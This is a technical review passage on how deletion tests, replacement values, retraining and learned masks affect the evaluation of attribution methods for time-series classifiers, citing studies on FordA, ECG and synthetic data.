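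Schlegel and Keim applied seven attribution methods to convolutional networks trained on three public datasets: FordA and FordB, which contain engine recordings, and ElectricDevices. For each training series, they overwrote the highest-scored 1% of points, then 2%, and so on up to 75%, until the predicted class changed. The combinations that changed the most predictions were:

| Dataset | Attribution method | Replacement | Predictions changed |
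|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Saliency (gradient-based) | Very low values, over stretches | 2,088 of 3,601 (58%) |
| FordB | KernelSHAP | Zero | 3,472 of 3,636 (95%) |
| ElectricDevices | KernelSHAP | Dataset maximum | 8,906 of 8,926 (99.8%) |

FordA was the only dataset in this study on which at most 60% of samples changed label, although Baer et al. report that this was true of most datasets.

The best attribution method depended on the replacement value. On FordA, occlusion ranked first when the value was zero. On ElectricDevices, integrated gradients did well only when the value was the dataset's mean. Schlegel and Keim therefore advise against choosing an attribution method based on a single replacement value.

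The high counts on FordB and ElectricDevices are weaker evidence for the maps than they look. The study compares the attribution methods with each other but not with replacing points in random order or from the lowest attribution up, so a replacement value that changes the prediction wherever it is placed would also produce a high count. On FordB, the predictions changed only after the test had overwritten much of the series. Schlegel and Keim suspect that their network had learned a range of values typical of one class and assigned everything else to the other, more like an outlier detector than the classifier they wanted.

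### One class can supply almost the whole score

A network like that would respond to deletion very differently in its two classes. In February 2025, Baer et al. looked for such differences in four datasets. FordA, FordB and Wafer (sensor data from semiconductor manufacturing) have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. They explained 300 test series per class with gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion, then overwrote each series 2% at a time until half of it had been replaced. They summarized the results with the degradation score, which compares deleting the highest-ranked points first with deleting the lowest-ranked points first.

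Baer et al. tried six replacements: zero, the average of the preceding tenth of the series, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, the value with its sign flipped, and the series maximum minus the value. The results for occlusion on FordA with InceptionTime show the pattern clearly. Baer et al. published the average score and a version adjusted for the gap between classes, which together give the approximate score of each class.

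| Replacement | Average score | Higher-scoring class | Lower-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.205 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Local average | 0.198 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.141 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Flipped sign | 0.061 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Uniform noise | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Maximum minus value | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Almost all of the test's score comes from one class, whichever replacement value is used. For the other class, deleting the highest-scored time steps first gives the same result as deleting the lowest-scored first.

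Baer et al. conclude that the most effective replacements often have the largest gaps between classes. In this table, the arithmetic nearly guarantees that. If one class always scores zero, the gap is twice the average, so it grows with the average. Uniform noise hardly affects either class, so its small gap doesn't make it a fairer replacement. The pattern is weaker on ElectricDevices. With occlusion and InceptionTime, the local average has the highest score of the six replacements, 0.290, but a smaller typical gap between classes than replacement with zeros or uniform noise.

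Baer et al. suggest that classifiers learn to associate particular replacement values with particular classes, as in the tall-spike example. Their FordB results look more like the default class that Schlegel and Keim suspected in their own FordB network, where anything unfamiliar counts as evidence for one class. With InceptionTime and occlusion, one class hardly responded to any of the six replacements, even though some of them, such as noise and flipped signs, have little in common as values. A third possibility is that the attribution maps are worse for the class that doesn't respond. We can't tell which explanation is right from real data, because nobody knows the correct maps, so Baer et al. used synthetic data in their second study.

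The replacement can even reverse the verdict on a set of maps. These are the average scores for Wafer with InceptionTime:

| Replacement | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | GradientSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.024 | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.016 | −0.098 | 0.119 | 0.177 | −0.204 |

Occlusion scores best of the five methods when the test replaces deleted steps with zeros and worst when it replaces them with noise. With noise, its score is so far below zero that the steps it ranks lowest appear to matter more than those it ranks highest. The maps and the network are the same in both rows. Occlusion may also have an advantage in the first row because it computes its scores by overwriting steps. If the software overwrote them with zeros when it made the maps, the test repeated the same operation.

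Baer et al. also tried constants between −2 and 2 on these datasets, whose series have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A value of 0.5 often worked best on FordA and FordB, and negative values mostly gave negative scores after adjustment for the class gap. The mean was therefore often not the most effective value for these networks, although it seems a natural neutral choice.

Because the classes score differently, an average also depends on how common each class is. For occlusion on Wafer, with zeros as the replacement value, the two classes score about 0.54 and 0.02. Baer et al. sampled the classes equally, but 89% of the series in the full test set belong to one class. Averaged over that set, the same maps would score about 0.48 if the common class is the higher-scoring one and about 0.07 if it isn't.

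### A penalty for gaps between classes

To make such gaps visible, Baer et al. subtract a penalty from the average degradation score:

adjusted score = average − α · ½ · |score of class 1 − score of class 0|

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the paper sets it to 1. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5, which looks moderately good. The penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

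With two equally common classes and α = 1, the adjusted score is always the score of the lower-scoring class, so a map gets no credit for doing better on the other class. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.2 have an average of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.2, which leaves 0.2.

The adjusted score is much less strict with many classes, where the penalty is half the average difference in score over all pairs of classes. If six of seven classes score 1 and the seventh scores 0, the average is 0.86 and only six of the 21 pairs differ, so the adjusted score is still 0.71. Baer et al. acknowledge that this averaging may hide class effects on ElectricDevices. Reporting the score for each class would show the problem directly.

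An adjusted score of zero also doesn't show whether the maps or the replacement failed. In the tall-spike example, correct maps would get a low adjusted score because writing zeros cannot lower the model's confidence in "not tall". Baer et al. suggest testing each series with several replacements that push the model towards different classes. However, as the example also shows, a value that is strong evidence for another class may change the prediction wherever the test writes it.

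### Retraining the model after deletion

Another approach is to make the overwritten series familiar to the model. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", for image classifiers. For time series it would work like this:

1. Compute an attribution map for every series in the training and test sets.
2. Overwrite the highest-scored steps, for example the top 30%, in both sets.
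3. Train a new network on the overwritten training set.
4. Measure how much less accurate it is on the overwritten test set than the original network was on the original test set.

The new network was trained on series with gaps, so its errors are more likely to come from missing information than from inputs unlike its training data.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that ROAR tests a different model from the one the maps explain. ROAR trains a new network on altered data, and two networks can be expected to work alike only if their training data come from the same distribution. Suppose a heartbeat contains two waves that each reveal the diagnosis, and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map marks the first wave, and ROAR deletes it. The new network learns to use the second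 wave and is just as accurate, so the map appears to have marked nothing important. A map that marked both waves would score better, even though it was wrong about the original network.

The new network can also learn to classify a series by where the gaps are, if the maps mark early steps in one class and late steps in the other. ROAR also requires a lot of computation, because every combination of attribution method and deletion level needs its own training run. And since it produces one accuracy figure for a whole dataset, it cannot be used to assess the map for a single patient.

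ROAR is useful for finding out how much information about the class remains in the data without the marked steps, which is a question about the dataset and its redundancy.

### Training with random corruption

Turbé and colleagues use a single network throughout and add noise to its training data. They replace a random share of each batch, between 0% and 80%, with Gaussian noise in blocks of one to seven steps. The deletion test replaces steps with the same kind of noise, so its inputs resemble those the network was trained on.

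They tested six attribution methods on convolutional networks, transformers and bidirectional LSTMs, which read the series both forwards and backwards. The first of their three datasets is synthetic and is meant to force a network to learn patterns over time. Each series has six channels of 500 steps with a slow background wave. Two randomly chosen channels also contain a faster wave that lasts 100 steps, and the class depends on the sum of the two faster waves' frequencies, as in the cycle counter's task. The other four channels may contain square waves as distractors. The second dataset is FordA, and the third is a set of 6,877 ECGs, which the networks classify by whether they show right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction.

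Turbé and colleagues use two metrics, both based on the relative fall in the model's confidence as the test overwrites more steps with positive scores. The first is the area under this curve when the highest-scored steps go first, which should be large. The second combines that area, A, with the area B obtained when the lowest-scored steps go first, which should be small:

A(1 − B) / (A + 1 − B)

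This rewards a method for identifying both the most and the least important steps. Its highest possible value is 0.5. The first metric gave these results for the ECGs:

| Method | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
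| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random scores | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Across the three datasets, sampled Shapley values ranked first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network. The exception was the convolutional network on ECGs, where DeepSHAP ranked first. The second metric gave similar rankings for the transformers and LSTMs but ranked DeepSHAP higher for the convolutional networks.

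KernelSHAP came last of the six methods in all nine combinations and scored below random in four of them. Schlegel and Keim, however, had found it the best method on FordB and ElectricDevices and a close second on FordA. The two studies also used different networks and measures, so the different replacement values may not be the only reason their results disagree.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the sizes of the scores are right. If the overwritten steps hold 40% of the total positive score, they should account for 40% of the fall in confidence caused by overwriting every positive step. None of the six methods followed this rule. The researchers conclude that the scores are more like a ranking, so a step with a score of 0.1 out of a total of 1 doesn't necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

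Their training makes the test inputs more familiar to the network, but these inputs still differ from the training data. Training places the noise at random, whereas the test places it where the map has high scores. A network may have seen thousands of ECGs with scattered noise and never one in which noise covers exactly the main spike in every lead. They therefore go too far in arguing that the training removes the shift in distribution and that any fall in confidence reflects lost information.

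Training with corrupted inputs may also change what the network relies on. A network that regularly loses up to 80% of its input during training may learn to spread its reliance over redundant time steps, while one trained normally can depend on a single wave. The results describe networks trained this way, and a hospital cannot apply the test to a model already in use without retraining it.

Even if the noise carried no information, the fall in confidence would differ between classes because some classes are more common than others. Of the 6,877 ECGs, 27% show the conduction fault, so a well-calibrated network that receives pure noise should give the fault a probability of 0.27. If the network's confidence in the correct class was close to 100% before the deletion, it can fall by up to 73 percentage points for an ECG with the fault but by only 27 for one without.

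### Averaging over replacements and classifiers

Researchers who cannot find a neutral replacement can use several and combine the results. AMEE, the committee test from *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen et al., 2024), overwrites the highlighted steps in several ways and measures how much accuracy each classifier in a committee of "referees" loses. It combines these losses into one number, called explanation power, that can be compared across attribution methods, referees and datasets. According to Nguyen's doctoral thesis, *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025), this number agreed closely with the known answers in synthetic data and with experts' annotations in selected real datasets.

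That agreement supports AMEE as a measure of which steps distinguish the classes, but a particular model may use only some of those steps, so the agreement doesn't show that AMEE measures faithfulness to that model.

A low result is also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) applied AMEE to CMJ, a dataset of recorded jumps, after joining all the channels into one long series. A version of SHAP ranked highest, but its result was close to that of a random explanation. Either none of the methods found the important steps, or the recordings are so redundant that removing those steps had little effect on the referee classifiers.

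Averaging over several replacement values still requires choosing which ones to include, and that choice can change the result. In Baer et al.'s results for InceptionTime on the Wafer dataset, occlusion averages 0.10 over all six replacements and GradientSHAP averages 0.07. Leaving out zero and "maximum minus value" reverses the order, with occlusion at 0.02 and GradientSHAP at 0.08.

A result that holds under every replacement is more convincing than an average across them. On FordA, plain gradients scored below zero with all six replacements and both networks, and on FordB they never scored above zero. For these networks, then, gradients fail to rank the steps correctly whichever of the six replacements the test uses. This finding appears to conflict with the success of gradient-based saliency in Schlegel and Keim's FordA experiment, which had no lowest-first comparison.

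### Generating a realistic replacement

The most recent remedy replaces a deleted stretch of the series with a generated one that could plausibly have occurred. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this both to explain predictions and to test the explanations.

GRAIL divides a series into regions, such as the P wave, the QRS complex (the main spike) and the T wave of a heartbeat. It describes each region by a few features, such as its level, trend and peak height. To remove a region, it draws new values for these features from reference data and generates a new stretch that joins smoothly to the neighbouring regions. The default generator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. GRAIL then scores the regions with Owen values, a form of Shapley values for grouped features.

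To measure faithfulness, Menadjiev and colleagues remove one region at a time and record how the model's output changes. They report the rank correlation between these changes and the regions' scores, which is 1 if both have the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They do this twice for every method, once with regenerated regions and once with a plain replacement spliced in. GRAIL had the highest correlation under regeneration on all six groups of data, ahead of 12 other methods, although on Wafer the winner was a version that finds its own regions. Under plain replacement the picture was very different:

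| Data | Removal in the test | GRAIL | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Regenerated | 0.872 | −0.288 | −0.227 |
| Synthetic | Plain | −0.184 | 0.568 | 0.491 |
| ECG | Regenerated | 0.828 | 0.518 | 0.662 |
| ECG | Plain | 0.374 | 0.426 | 0.478 |
| FordA | Regenerated | 0.864 | 0.077 | 0.043 |
| FordA | Plain | 0.048 | 0.311 | 0.405 |

On the synthetic data, GRAIL is the best of the 13 methods when the test removes a region by regenerating it, and the worst under the other kind of removal. Menadjiev and colleagues recognise the reason, which they call "teaching to the test". GRAIL's scores are average changes in the model's output when GRAIL regenerates a region, and the test measures the same change using the same kind of generator. Some agreement is guaranteed, just as occlusion with zeros exactly predicts the effect of replacing a single value with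 zero. GRAIL's result of 0.872 therefore mostly confirms that it computes what it was designed to compute.

Plain replacement isn't neutral either, because most of the other methods compute their scores by filling gaps with fixed values. The ECG results are the most informative because the two kinds of removal agree better there. GRAIL's correlation under plain replacement is clearly positive, so its ranking partly holds up under a test it wasn't built for. Menadjiev and colleagues state that GRAIL still scores best on real data under the kind of removal the other methods use. Their results don't support this, because eight of the 12 other methods scored higher than GRAIL on the ECGs under plain replacement, and all 12 did on FordA.

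Regeneration would still deserve more weight if the generated stretches were realistic. Menadjiev and colleagues checked this and found that their generator, a Gaussian process, fits annotated ECGs much better than synthetic data, whose background is independent noise that a smooth curve imitates badly. So GRAIL's lead is largest where the replacements are least realistic. The generator's uncertainty estimates were also wrong on both kinds of data. Replacing the Gaussian process with a neural network changed the results again. On the synthetic data, GRAIL's correlation under plain replacement rose from −0.09 with the Gaussian process to 0.34 with a variational autoencoder and 0.44 with a diffusion model. Under regeneration, it fell from 0.66 to 0.61 with the autoencoder and 0.43 with the diffusion model, although the diffusion model had a much smaller computing budget.

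A realistic replacement can also make the test work better for one class than for another. By default, GRAIL draws the features of a removed region from normal examples, so that each score describes a deviation from normal. Regenerating the QRS complex of an abnormal beat makes it look normal and should change the prediction. In a normal beat, regeneration replaces one normal spike with another, so the output may barely change even if the model relies on the spike. Drawing from a different reference group hardly changed GRAIL's average correlation on the ECGs, which stayed between 0.67 and 0.70, but an average over all beats can hide a difference between classes, as it did on FordA.

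A test could avoid some of the circularity by using a generator that did not help produce the explanations, and by reporting the result for each class separately.

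## What happens when different tests score the same explanations

Synthetic data allow researchers to score the same attribution maps against the planted signal and with a deletion test. Ismail and colleagues did both in 2020 and found that the maps whose highlighted inputs lowered accuracy the most when deleted were often low in precision. In June 2025, Baer and colleagues designed an experiment around this kind of conflict to find out why deletion tests score one class so much higher than another, a gap they had found on real data.

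### Eight datasets scored twice

Each series in the experiment has 150 time steps of Gaussian noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern is a constant shift in level, a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern lasts 60 steps, and its height is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the other four, the height is always 2, and the pattern lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

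Baer and colleagues trained ResNet and InceptionTime on 1,000 series per dataset. Accuracy was at least 90%, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different height, where it was 72%. They then explained 300 test series per dataset with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

Their location score starts from AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, and corrects for the share p of the series that the pattern covers:

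location score = (AUPR − p) / (1 − p)

A random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The deletion test used the degradation score, with zeros and Gaussian noise as replacement values, and deleted as many steps as the pattern contains.

The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six of the eight. The average rank correlation between the two scores, computed separately for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Because each correlation covers only one class, the gap between classes cannot explain these low values.

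Different tests can give very different results for the same explanations. For ResNet on sine waves of different length, integrated gradients had almost the same location score in both classes (0.14 and 0.17), but its degradation scores, with zeros as the replacement values, were 0.74 for class 0 and −0.03 for class 1.

The reversal comes mostly from one of the two networks. These are averages of the published scores over the six datasets with pulses, sine waves and trends:

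| Network | Location, class 0 | Location, class 1 | Deletion, class 0 | Deletion, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| InceptionTime | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

With ResNet, the two tests give better scores to opposite classes in all six datasets. With InceptionTime, both give better scores to class 1 in four of the six. So whether the tests conflict depends on what the particular network has learned.

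### Possible causes of the disagreement

Baer and colleagues show that the tests disagree, but they don't test why. For level shifts, they suggest that the methods highlight the points where the level changes but not the plateau between them. This could give even a faithful map a low location score. If a model used only the five steps at each end of a 60-step plateau, and the map ranked those ten steps first and all the others at random, the map's location score would be about 0.28. The scores for level shifts were low, but a bad map would also score low. Scoring the maps against the edges alone would have helped to tell the two cases apart.

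They also acknowledge that a model may need only part of a pattern, or may use something outside it. This is likely in the datasets where the patterns differ in length. A 30-step sine wave is identical to the first half of a 60-step one, so the evidence for class 0 is that the wave stops. A faithful map for class 0 could highlight the quiet stretch where the wave would have continued, but the answer key marks that stretch as irrelevant. This would lower the location score for class 0, the class that usually scored lower.

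Preprocessing may have spread the class information even further. Baer and colleagues standardise the series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training. If they standardise each series separately, this shrinks the background noise more in series with taller waves. For the sine waves of different height, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A classifier that measured only the noise in the 90 steps outside the wave would then be right more than 90% of the time.

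A third possible cause is that the network treats the replacement value as evidence for one class. Baer and colleagues argue that accuracy above 90% rules out a bias towards either class, but accuracy on intact series doesn't show how a network classifies damaged ones. ResNet's scores look like those of a network that assigns damaged series to class 1. In such a network, deletion would lower confidence in class 0 and leave confidence in class 1 unchanged. Overwriting random time steps and counting how often the network predicts each class would test this directly.

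When the patterns differ in length, the test also deletes 30 steps for class 0 but 60 for class 1. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the test deletes 60 steps in both classes when the patterns differ in height, and the tests still give opposite classes the better score in three of those four datasets.

Baer and colleagues take the class gap in the location scores as a sign that attribution methods really work better for some classes. That follows only if the answer key is equally good for both classes, and the quiet stretch after a short wave is a reason to doubt that it is.

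### Two deletion tests that disagree

Deletion tests can also conflict with each other. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of SHAP on five datasets and four classifiers. They cut each series into segments in eight ways and used two reference inputs: a series of zeros and the average training series.

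Segments of equal length usually did as well as or better than more elaborate divisions. When segments differed in length, dividing each segment's SHAP value by its length before ranking the time steps also helped. For example, a 10-step segment with a value of 2 contributes 0.2 per step and a 40-step segment with a value of 4 contributes 0.1, so the steps in the shorter segment should rank higher.

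They scored the maps with two tests, InterpretTime and AUC Difference. InterpretTime is Turbé and colleagues' test, with its two metrics, extended to four kinds of replacement. AUC Difference takes its replacement values from the average series of the "opposite class", the class that gives the model least confidence in its original prediction. They run a deletion test and an insertion test with these values, and the score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

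InterpretTime's two metrics agreed in every case that Papadeas and colleagues analysed. This is weak support for either, because the second metric is calculated partly from the first. AUC Difference gave a different answer in several cases:

- On GunPoint with MiniRocket, which feeds the outputs of many convolutional filters to a linear classifier, InterpretTime preferred the zero reference and AUC Difference preferred the average one.
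- On MilitaryPress, a dataset of recorded exercises, also with MiniRocket, AUC Difference always preferred the average reference. InterpretTime's preference changed with the replacement value.
- On light curves from the Kepler space telescope with ResNet, AUC Difference found little difference between the references for most segmentations. InterpretTime preferred zero with one kind of mean as the replacement and the average series with another.

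Two differences in the rules could produce these splits. InterpretTime deletes only time steps with positive scores, while AUC Difference ranks all steps by the absolute value of their scores. Suppose three steps contribute 5, −4 and 1 to a model's output of 2, and a map reports these numbers. Setting the steps to zero in order of absolute value changes the output from 2 to −3, then to 1, then to 0. Deleting only the positive steps changes it from 2 to −3, then to −4. The same correct map therefore looks much better under InterpretTime's rule.

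The replacement values in AUC Difference also bias it toward the average reference. In a linear model with weights wₜ, SHAP with the average reference gives step t a score of wₜ(xₜ − mₜ), where m is the average training series. If there are two equally common classes with average series a and b, m lies halfway between them. For a typical series of the first class, with x = a, the score is ½wₜ(aₜ − bₜ). AUC Difference replaces aₜ with bₜ, which changes the output by wₜ(aₜ − bₜ), twice the score. The scores therefore rank the steps correctly by construction, much as GRAIL's did under regeneration. MiniRocket isn't linear in the input, so this only partly explains its GunPoint result.

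As InterpretTime overwrote more of each GunPoint series, MiniRocket's accuracy with the average reference fell slightly and then rose again, never dropping to the level of guessing. In the example that Papadeas and colleagues plot, confidence in the original class hardly changed, which gives a score near zero. They attribute this to training without the random corruption that Turbé and colleagues use, which they left out after it made their non-neural classifiers less accurate. They didn't vary the corruption, the treatment of negative scores and the replacement values separately, so their results can't show which of these caused the GunPoint split. Testing each treatment of negative scores with each set of replacement values would separate the effects of those two.

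On MilitaryPress, the paper concludes that the average reference is better because it scores better on most of the measures. Deciding by the number of measures assumes that they are independent and equally relevant, and neither is true here.

### Fifty-two metrics and little overlap

Most researchers take their tests from existing software. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, searched GitHub and found six maintained packages that explain time-series classifiers. Three of these also evaluate explanations, and together they offer 52 metrics. Of these metrics, 27 change the input and observe how the model responds, 15 compare the explanation with a known answer, and 10 do neither.

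Only two of the 52 metrics were designed for time series. Both compare an attribution map with a known mask, so neither works on real recordings that lack one. Six others accept only images. Only one metric, the area under the ROC curve, is available in all three packages, so two studies that use different packages may have no metric in common. Even that metric has only two separate implementations, because one package takes its metrics from another.

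Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. Two metrics in these packages are called "Sufficiency". One keeps only the highest-scored features and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. The other checks whether inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction.

The same attribution method can also produce different maps in different software packages. Peter and colleagues ran integrated gradients from two packages on the same ECG classifier, with the same zero reference and 50 steps along the path. Over 443 ECGs, the rank correlation between the two packages' maps averaged −0.14, and no ECG had a correlation above 0.5. The other four methods they compared gave identical maps in both packages.

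Only one of the two versions highlighted the M-shaped wave that cardiologists use to recognise the heart condition. That makes its maps more plausible, but the network may not rely on the wave. Completeness is a better check, because a correct implementation must satisfy it approximately.

### Location, necessity and sufficiency

These tests measure different properties, and a map can have one without the others:

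- **Location:** the map marks the steps that contain the pattern defining the class.
- **Necessity:** the model's prediction fails when those steps are overwritten.
- **Sufficiency:** the prediction survives when only those steps remain.

Location tests compare a map with the position of the planted signal in the data, so a researcher can score the map without running the model. Necessity and sufficiency tests measure how the model's output responds when parts of the input are replaced, so their results depend on the replacement value. If the model has learned a shortcut, a map can pass both of these tests and still miss the planted signal.

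The function from the first section, f(x) = 2·x₁ + max(x₃, x₄), shows that sufficiency and necessity can favor different steps. With input (1, 5, 4, 3), its output is 6. If a map may mark only two steps, steps 1 and 3 are the best choice for sufficiency, because keeping them and setting the others to zero preserves the full output. Steps 3 and 4 are the best choice for necessity, because setting them to zero lowers the output by 4. Setting steps 1 and 3 to zero lowers it by only 3, because step 4 still contributes 3 through the maximum.

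*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter definition of necessity, under which deleting the set must bring the output close to its average for uninformative inputs. With zeros as the uninformative input, a necessary set here must contain steps 1, 3 and 4. The paper proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one feature, though possibly only one, if the tolerance is small and each set still qualifies when features are added to it.

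*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanation methods on one series from a real dataset of movements related to epilepsy. Each method marked half of the series, and each marked half was enough to preserve the classifier's prediction. Overwriting the marked half lowered confidence by 0.740 for one method, 0.514 for another and only 0.001 for the third. For the third method, the unmarked half was therefore also enough on its own, so neither half was necessary. All three maps would have passed an insertion test. On synthetic data, however, Ma and colleagues treat the planted regions as both sufficient and necessary, which may not be true of the trained classifier.

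Other papers use one word for several properties. *AnchorMoE* (2026) uses "faithfulness" both for overlap with planted patterns and for the accuracy of a separate classifier retrained on the top 20% of time steps. Overlap measures location, and the retrained classifier's accuracy measures how much class information those steps contain, so neither tests what the original model needs. One of the paper's datasets also has a weak offset that differs between classes but is missing from the answer key, which causes the same problem as the decoy in the forecasting benchmark. By contrast, *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports location separately from its insertion and deletion results, so readers can see when the results conflict.

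Scores can also be right or wrong in size, which is a further property. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four inputs and an output of 20 for which three explanations each win a different test:

| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Squared error in predicting single deletions (lower is better) | Output lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Output lost when the top two are deleted (higher is better) |
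|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one input, but its two highest-scored inputs alone preserve almost none of the output. All three columns contain correct measurements of the same model, so better measurement can't resolve the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation can be tested only if it comes with a definite claim about the model, and that the claim should depend on how people will use the explanation.

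Their main case is the list of reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse a loan. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 when they occur together, but not at all separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a letter limited to two reasons would list the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting an error in either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter.

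Ranking factors by deleting them one at a time would fix this letter. But it would leave out both factors if either alone were enough to trigger the penalty, just as occlusion misses redundant time steps.

For time-series models, the choice of test likewise depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to remove a sensor needs to know whether the remaining channels are sufficient for the model. A nurse who suspects that a loose electrode set off an alarm needs to know whether its readings were necessary for the alarm to sound. A researcher looking for an unknown sign of disease in the recordings needs to know its location, which a map that is perfectly faithful to the model may not show.

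## Methods designed for time series and how their rankings change with the metric

Integrated gradients and SHAP ignore the order of time steps. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups built attribution methods for time series, mainly to avoid running the model on series in which some values had been replaced with zeros. These methods generate the replacement values, learn them, or train a second model that can handle missing values. Each approach adds its own assumption, and its attributions can become unfaithful where that assumption fails. Each group reported better results than earlier methods, but in 2025 Jang and colleagues scored seven of the new methods with a new metric on hospital data, and all seven ranked below integrated gradients, which dates from 2017.

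### Replacement values from a generator: FIT and WinIT

Tonekaboni and colleagues published FIT in 2020 for models that update their prediction whenever new readings arrive. To score channel i at step t, FIT compares the updated prediction, p(after), with two others. The first, p(before), is the prediction before the new readings arrived. The second, p(i only), is the prediction when the model receives the new reading of channel i and a generator fills in the other channels from past values.

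FIT score = KL(p(after) ‖ p(before)) − KL(p(after) ‖ p(i only))

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. The score is therefore the total shift in the prediction minus the part that channel i alone does not reproduce. Suppose new readings raise a patient's predicted risk from 0.5 to 0.9. If the model gives 0.8 when only the new heart rate is real and 0.6 when only the new blood pressure is real, heart rate scores 0.33 and blood pressure 0.14.

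FIT assumes that a reading affects the prediction immediately, so it assigns no importance to a reading at hour 3 that changes only the prediction at hour 6. Leung and colleagues' WinIT (2023) accounts for such delays by resampling one channel over a whole window. If resampling hours 3 to 6 changes the hour-6 prediction by 0.4, and resampling hours 4 to 6 changes it by 0.1, then the importance of hour 3 for that prediction is the difference, 0.3. WinIT combines these differences over several later predictions.

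Both methods depend on the generator removing the information in a reading while still producing a realistic value. A poor generator produces unrealistic values, much as overwriting with zeros does. But a very good generator can make an important reading look unimportant. In a smooth temperature trace, for example, the next value is so predictable that the generated value nearly equals the real one, so replacing the reading barely changes the model's output even if the model relies on it heavily. The standard generators also require readings at regular intervals. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) had to adapt both methods to a hospital model that takes irregularly timed events as input.

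### Learned masks: Dynamask, ExtrMask and ContraLSP

Learned masks now dominate research on explaining time-series models, according to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*. Crabbé and van der Schaar started this line of work in 2021 with Dynamask, which optimises a separate mask for each series and replaces masked values with an average of nearby values. It also penalises abrupt changes in the mask between consecutive time steps.

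Dynamask assumes that blurring destroys whatever the model uses, which is true of a narrow spike but not of a slow trend. In the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, for example, blurring replaces the 3 with the average of 2, 3 and 4, which is also 3. A model that relies on the level of a steadily rising temperature would give the same output after the blur, so the mask could wrongly mark the steps that matter to the model as unnecessary. The smoothness penalty adds the assumption that influence spreads over neighbouring steps, which makes the mask less likely to pick out a single decisive reading.

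Enguehard's ExtrMask (2023) trains a neural network to produce the replacement values while it learns the mask. The model receives m·x + (1 − m)·r(x), where m is the mask and r(x) is the network's replacement, and the optimiser searches for a small mask that preserves the prediction. This works only if the replacement carries no evidence about the answer. But the network takes the whole series as input, so it could copy the important part into r(x), and an empty mask would then preserve the prediction. ExtrMask discourages this by penalising large replacement values, so the strength of the penalty partly determines which steps the mask marks.

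Liu and colleagues' ContraLSP (2024) uses gates that push mask values towards 0 or 1. It also constrains the replacement by contrastive learning, which pulls some examples together and pushes others apart. The replacement should look like real data but not support the original prediction. However, a realistic value can be evidence for another class, as in the tall-spike example. The mask then shows what separates the series from that class, which may be only part of what the model uses.

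### Trained surrogates: TimeX and TimeX++

TimeX, introduced by Queen and colleagues in 2023, instead trains a surrogate, a second network that imitates the original model. The surrogate is also trained on masked series, so inputs with gaps resemble its training data. Another component learns which cells the surrogate relies on. The resulting map is faithful to the original model only if that model relies on the same cells. It may not, because two models can agree on all real data and still use different inputs, as the forecasters f₁ and f₃ did.

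The mask can also encode the class. The component that generates it receives the whole series, so it could learn to mark the first step of every normal heartbeat and the last step of every abnormal one. The surrogate would then classify perfectly from the position of the mark, and the map would be meaningless. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists such signalling among TimeX's possible problems.

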